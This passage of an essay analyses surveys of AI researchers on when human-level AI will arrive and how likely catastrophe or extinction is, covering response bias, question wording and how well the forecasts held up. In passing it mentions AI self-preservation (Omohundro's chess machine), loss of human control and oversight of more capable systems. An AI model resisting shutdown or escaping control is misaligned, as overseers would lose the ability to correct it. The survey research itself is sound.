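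Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Stuart Russell's own summary of the argument about badly specified goals that Muehlhauser had taken from him. Russell wrote that a machine whose goal leaves out something people care about may push that thing to an extreme. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and said the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness".

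When asked whether Russell's statement pointed at an important problem, 11% of respondents said it wasn't a real problem, 19% said it wasn't an important one, 31% called it moderately important, 34% very important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field. In total, 70% considered the problem at least moderately important. However, the statement doesn't mention extinction, and a researcher who had watched a program exploit a badly written objective could agree with it without worrying about extinction.

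The next question was how valuable it was to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Most respondents (63%) said it was less valuable or much less valuable, 28% said it was as valuable, and just over 8% said it was more valuable. A third thought the problem harder than others in the field and only about a quarter thought it easier, so the low ratings weren't due to a belief that it was easy.

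Finally, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Grace and colleagues defined this research broadly. Their examples included research on making algorithms easier to interpret, on policies to spread the benefits of AI, and on existential risks. People could therefore support it for ordinary reasons, as they could the open letter of January 2015.

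### What this did to the claims of 2014 to 2016

Roughly half the field or more considered the danger real but improbable. This counts against the claim in the headline of Etzioni's article that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat. It also counts against Popular Science's phrase "extreme minority", unless the magazine meant people who thought disaster likely, since only 3% did.

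The survey results gave more support to the points Etzioni argued in the article itself. Few respondents thought HLMI was close, and most saw no special value in working on Russell's problem yet. Many also shared his irritation with the press. AI Impacts sorted 74 written answers about what the public gets wrong. Of the respondents, 13 said the public underestimated how far away human-level AI was, 11 mentioned the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and 7 blamed fiction. Only 2 thought the public believed strong AI was further off than it was.

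The results were mixed for Dafoe and Russell. They had written that more than half of the TOP100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The new medians for those two outcomes, 10% and 5%, add up to 15%, but the sum of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the sums, so this doesn't confirm the claim for machine-learning authors. Their title, "Yes, We Are Worried", fits the 39% who thought Russell's problem was at least very important, but is hard to reconcile with the 63% who would have preferred people to work on something else.

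Scott Alexander's 2015 guess holds up best. He suggested that skeptics and believers agreed there was a problem and disagreed mainly about when to start working on it. The 70% and the 63% taken together fit that guess, although it doesn't account for the 30% who saw no important problem.

Another result may help explain why the dispute arose. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, more than half of respondents said "not much". But their dates were scattered across the century and beyond, so many of them must have been wrong about their colleagues' views. A researcher who told a journalist in 2015 what "the field" believed could have been sincere and still have described the views of only a small part of it.

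### Alexander's complaint about the answers

Alexander reviewed the survey on Slate Star Codex in June 2017. He praised it warmly and disclosed that its lead author was his girlfriend. But he wrote that everything the experts said about the dates for HLMI and full automation "contradicts each other and quite often themselves". He concluded that researchers were very unsure, and that people should stop claiming no serious researcher expected human-level AI before 2050, since some were nearly certain it would arrive by then.

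He also noticed that respondents expected their own job, AI researcher, to be the last of the four on the list to be automated. One explanation was vanity, and another was that they knew in detail how hard their own work was but had only a vague idea of how hard a bestselling novelist's was.

The experts' calm puzzled him most. He estimated that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years, 40% thought an "intelligence explosion" more likely than not to follow, and 70% accepted Russell's argument. He multiplied the three figures to estimate that 14% believed AI might arrive soon, become superintelligent and be hostile. Yet only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field, and 1.4% thought it much more valuable to work on than other problems.

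The 14% is too high, because its first ingredient is wrong. The 10% chance within 9 years was an average across respondents, and the plain medians show that fewer than half of them gave HLMI a chance that large within ten years. Multiplying shares also works only if the three beliefs are unrelated, which Alexander admitted he couldn't check without the individual answers. (He slipped on harm as well. He gave 40% for neutral outcomes where the paper has 20%, and then found the results "pretty much the same" as the TOP100's, which were means.)

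Alexander's puzzle doesn't depend on that calculation. One might expect people who put a 5% chance on something like human extinction to rank it above most other problems in computer science. He compared those who don't to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but are astonished when someone suggests giving the money away.

A respondent who expected HLMI in 40 or 90 years could consistently think the danger grave and doubt that anyone in 2016 knew enough to reduce it. Andrew Ng shared that doubt about present work, but he was also confident that the danger was remote. The survey can't show how many respondents reasoned this way and how many had never considered their answers together.

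Alexander wrote that people who said real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research were "now just empirically wrong".

### The forecasts against events

The respondents also forecast when AI would reach 32 narrower achievements, and ten years later many of these forecasts can be checked. The table gives the date by which each achievement listed had a 50% chance of being reached, according to the averaged answers.

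| Achievement | Answers | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 2020 | In 2019 a program beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 30 | 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 42 | 2026 | ChatGPT and its successors, from late 2022 |
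| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 45 | 2050 | By late 2025 |

The forecasts looked respectable for the first few years. Levermore (2023) reviewed the list in March 2023 and judged that respondents had expected 9 of the achievements by then and that 10 had happened. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25, so 0.21 is only slightly better than knowing nothing. Levermore also tried stretching and shrinking all the forecasts by a factor of 1.5, and both changes made the score worse.

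Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, joked that the only people to foresee the recent leap in AI were the 352 researchers Grace had surveyed. A commenter on the forum post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* thought they had been lucky. Researchers in a later survey predicted that several achievements were five years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months, and at least one had clearly happened already.

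The clearest miss was in mathematics. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave a median 5% chance that machines would match the best Putnam entrants within ten years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human scored 90.

Researchers also came to expect machines to do research mathematics sooner. In 2016, their averaged answers gave machines a 50% chance of routinely proving new theorems fit for top journals by 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked again in 2023 and got a date of about 2045, as they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

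Other forecasts are still unresolved. Respondents gave machines an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2049. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that a follow-up survey in 2019 put that date at 2034. Respondents to the 2016 survey, whatever their region, expected the job of AI researcher to last at least 80 more years.

None of this is a fault in the survey. Grace and colleagues measured what machine-learning authors believed more reliably than anyone had before. Respondents wrongly believed that machines were decades away from matching the best Putnam entrants. Grace and colleagues later wrote that there were signs "these experts are not accurate forecasters" across the questions they had asked.

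Etzioni and his critics had argued over which poll properly represented the experts, but even a representative poll would not establish how far off superintelligence was. The 2016 survey settled much of what researchers thought, yet its dates could still be wrong by decades in either direction. The 5% probability given to extremely bad outcomes is even harder to judge, because nobody can check it until HLMI exists, and decent forecasts about poker and school essays are very little reason to trust it.

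## How far wording and non-response shape the answers

Critics suspect that in every poll of AI researchers, including the 2016 survey, worried people are more likely to answer and the wording produces the result. Later rounds of the 2016 survey, now called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), help test both suspicions. Katja Grace's team kept most questions the same and gave different versions of some to random groups.

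The team repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, and offered them $50 each. The median respondent again estimated a 5% chance that HLMI, if it came, would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of those who answered, 58% put the chance at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

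Most of these respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, up from about half in 2016.

### The people who didn't answer

Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15% took part in the 2023 survey. A commenter under the AI Impacts announcement of the results thought this was too few to learn much from. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey. Some leading medical journals want a response rate of at least 60% before they will publish a survey.

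Grace asked where the commenter had got this impression of researchers, and why that source was less biased than the survey. The impression came from conversations with two computer science professors.

Another commenter estimated how much non-response could have biased the results. If researchers concerned about the risk had been three times as likely to answer as the rest, the roughly 40% of respondents who gave catastrophe a chance of 10% or more would represent about 20% of the field. The commenter found a threefold difference implausible because the largest differences between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold.

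The same calculation works for the 58% of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The table shows what the response rates among them and among everyone else would have to be, given the overall rate of 15%, if their true share of the field were smaller.

| True share who would say 5% or more | Of these, share who answered | Of the others, share who answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
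| 50% | 17% | 13% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 35% | 8% | 4 |
| 10% | 87% | 7% | 12 |

The exact median is sensitive to who responded. If the more worried researchers were more than 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others, their true share would be less than half and the median would drop below 5%. Differences of that size do occur. For instance, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

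The broader finding is much more reliable. If only a tenth of researchers saw a 5% risk, 87% of them and 7% of everyone else would have had to answer to produce the survey's result. It is hard to believe that an email from strangers about "the future of AI progress" could have led to such different response rates.

In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gave Grace's reasons for thinking non-response bias was small. The invitation did not mention risk, though it did link to earlier surveys. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

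Her best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. That figure therefore doesn't depend on activists, since people who have hardly considered a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they fear it. The $50 payment is a more likely reason for them to have taken part.

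The argument about drop-outs is weaker for the earlier rounds. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished, and the mean probability for the worst outcome was 14%, against 9% in 2023, while the median was 5% in both years. Some of the difference in means could be due to unworried people leaving early, though researchers may also have changed their minds.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of people who had and hadn't responded. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, but those who did respond had views similar to other respondents', with 59% putting the chance of the worst outcome at 5% or more. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment (10%), so more responses from them would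 probably have raised the overall estimate.

None of this can show what the other 85% believe. Public records list researchers' citations and employers but not their opinions, and a researcher who finds the subject silly can delete an email without much thought. In 2024 Grace added a link for people who wanted to explain why they were declining. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned fears about the consequences of such research, including that it would draw attention away from present problems. Those explanations are hardly more informative than the three replies Müller and Bostrom got when they followed up with their own non-respondents.

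Another team's result is a further reason not to rely on the exact figure. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and others asked authors from two of these conferences nearly the same question, and 20% responded. The respondents' median for the worst outcome was 2%.

### First impressions and familiarity

Grace's best defence against the charge of bias is that people who had barely considered the subject also said 5%. But if they did, 5% was a first impression for many respondents, which is a reason to give the answers less weight as expert judgement. The commenter who had defended the response rate thought this a much larger complication than non-response.

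Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Thinking about the subject may make people see more danger in it, or people who already fear the danger may spend more time thinking about it.

Field explored this in the 2025 survey of 111 people. Respondents rated their knowledge of several ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's self-preserving chess machine. 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.)

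The people who knew least about these ideas tended to worry least. "Scalable oversight", for example, refers to methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

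Reading the AI safety literature may make experts worry more, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of the pattern also comes from AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. Their nine average scores are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them, and their average on the off-switch statement is so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 22%. There would still be a gap, but worry might have led people to read the literature, rather than the literature making them worry.

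In an experiment that bears on this more directly, Field had each respondent read one of four passages chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, one might expect Russell's explanation to have changed opinions more. Still, only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 20 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

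The sample has other weaknesses. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at one conference but also about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme. Field also told everyone in the consent form that the survey was about AI safety concepts, which Grace had taken care not to do.

### Whom the pollsters invited

The choice of whom to survey can affect the answers far more than non-response does. The groups in this table estimated the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, except that the summit's estimate covered any cause.

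| Group | Date | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, at a summit | February 2026 | 59 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard book event, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | about 50% |
| The same audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | about 70% |

The questions differed. The summit's question covered the years before 2100, while the Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and then choose from seven ranges. More than two years of rapid progress also separate the authors' answers from those of the other two groups. But the summit was for people who worked on existential risk, and few people choose that work if they think the risk is 1%.

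The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). At the event, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Before the talk, people who knew little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as people who knew a lot, so knowledge of the subject doesn't explain the 50%. A more likely explanation is that people who already found the book's title plausible were more inclined to attend.

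The audience at Harvard also rated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about extinction, and 93% agreed with it before the talk. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. The audience at the talk was mostly older people from outside the university.

A high response rate does not make the people polled representative of AI researchers. About 180 people attended, and 129 of them (72%) answered the first poll, a rate medical journals would accept. The result is a good measure of what that audience thought, but the ESPAI is a much better guide to what AI researchers thought, despite its 15% response rate.

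The same goes for recruiting at conferences. The AGI group, from the Oxford conferences, had the best response rate in the Müller–Bostrom survey and also the highest mean probability of existential catastrophe, 24%, against 18% for PT-AI and 8% for the TOP100 authors. The comparable ESPAI means were 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so the few TOP100 authors who answered were a better guide to published researchers than the conference-goers. (The later surveys define HLMI more strictly, so the match is only approximate.)

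The conference-goers were still nothing like the Harvard audience. Their estimates were perhaps double those of ordinary researchers, not ten times as high.

Choosing different experts can also lower the estimate. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events. Nobody has shown whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for this question.

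### Tasks, occupations and dates

In 2023 the averaged answers gave an even chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047 and of full automation, which covers every occupation, by 2116. This 69-year gap is larger than any change in opinion the survey has recorded. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date moved 48 years earlier.

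The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and they put the 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 for a 50% chance combines the two sets of answers.

Grace's team also asked a version of Robin Hanson's question about progress in researchers' own areas. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human ability in 19 years, compared with the roughly 200 years implied by Hanson's informal survey.

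Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The questions about particular jobs that came before the question about full automation may have reminded people of difficulties. Some may also have imagined employers replacing their workers, although the question said, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

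That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, says the full-automation estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question ruled out deployment. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers checked it. If many respondents read the question the same way, 2116 is a forecast of something slower than HLMI, and the two dates conflict less than they seem to.

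### 5% or one in 15 million

Wording affects estimates of harm too. In the 2023 survey, one random group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome itself. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

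The Forecasting Research Institute found an effect much larger than a factor of two in an experiment it published in 2023. The participants were college graduates, not AI experts. When they gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* puts the difference at a factor of 750,000.

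If AI researchers are like these graduates, their 5% could mean almost anything. Nobody would get off Müller's plane at one in 15 million.

Grace replied in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who believed the risk was tiny, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and those answers are hard to read as attempts to express a one-in-a-million risk. She added that, as far as she knew, the effect had appeared only once, and that people who had thought hard about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's.

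The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because the graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, yet their median in percentages was 5%, the same as the researchers'. But the 1-in-X version isn't neutral either. It showed people examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, which could have pulled their answers down as much as a percentage scale pulls them up. The experiment shows that the graduates had no stable number in mind, but it doesn't show that the smaller number was their real opinion.

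Researchers are more used to probabilities, so their answers may change less with the wording. Giving a random half of them the 1-in-X version of the question would test this.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute had its own wording problem in 2025, with an expert panel that it surveys repeatedly. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The panel members then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

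On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". The institute reported this as the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance. But an expert might feel sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", because experts always disagree, and still think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute mistook a predicted share of experts for a probability, the reverse of a mistake newspapers made in 2015, when they reported an average probability of 18% as 18% of experts.

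The writer of the forum post objected to this in November 2025. One of the institute's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, but agreed to say more clearly that the scenarios were only the "best matching" ones. After the blogger titotal took up the argument, the institute changed its report, which by 2 December presented the 23% as a predicted share of the panel.

The writer also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, with AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Offering no slower option, the writer argued, would lead respondents to expect more progress. That complaint is reasonable, but the example dated quickly, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

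### Newer results

Grace ran the ESPAI again in 2024, and in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. A survey reported by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had about 50% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, but AI Impacts put its response rate at 4%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its expert panel in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

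The speed of progress ought to affect the answer, so this fivefold difference is not a framing effect. But anyone quoting the 2% or the 10% has to say what speed of progress the experts were assuming. Both numbers are also well below the 25% from the summit and the 50% from Harvard a few months earlier, so the time since 2023 is unlikely to be the main reason those were so high.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. Researchers may well have become more cautious in three years, but the ESPAI asked which speed of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's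 future. Someone could answer "the current speed" and still want the leading companies to slow down.
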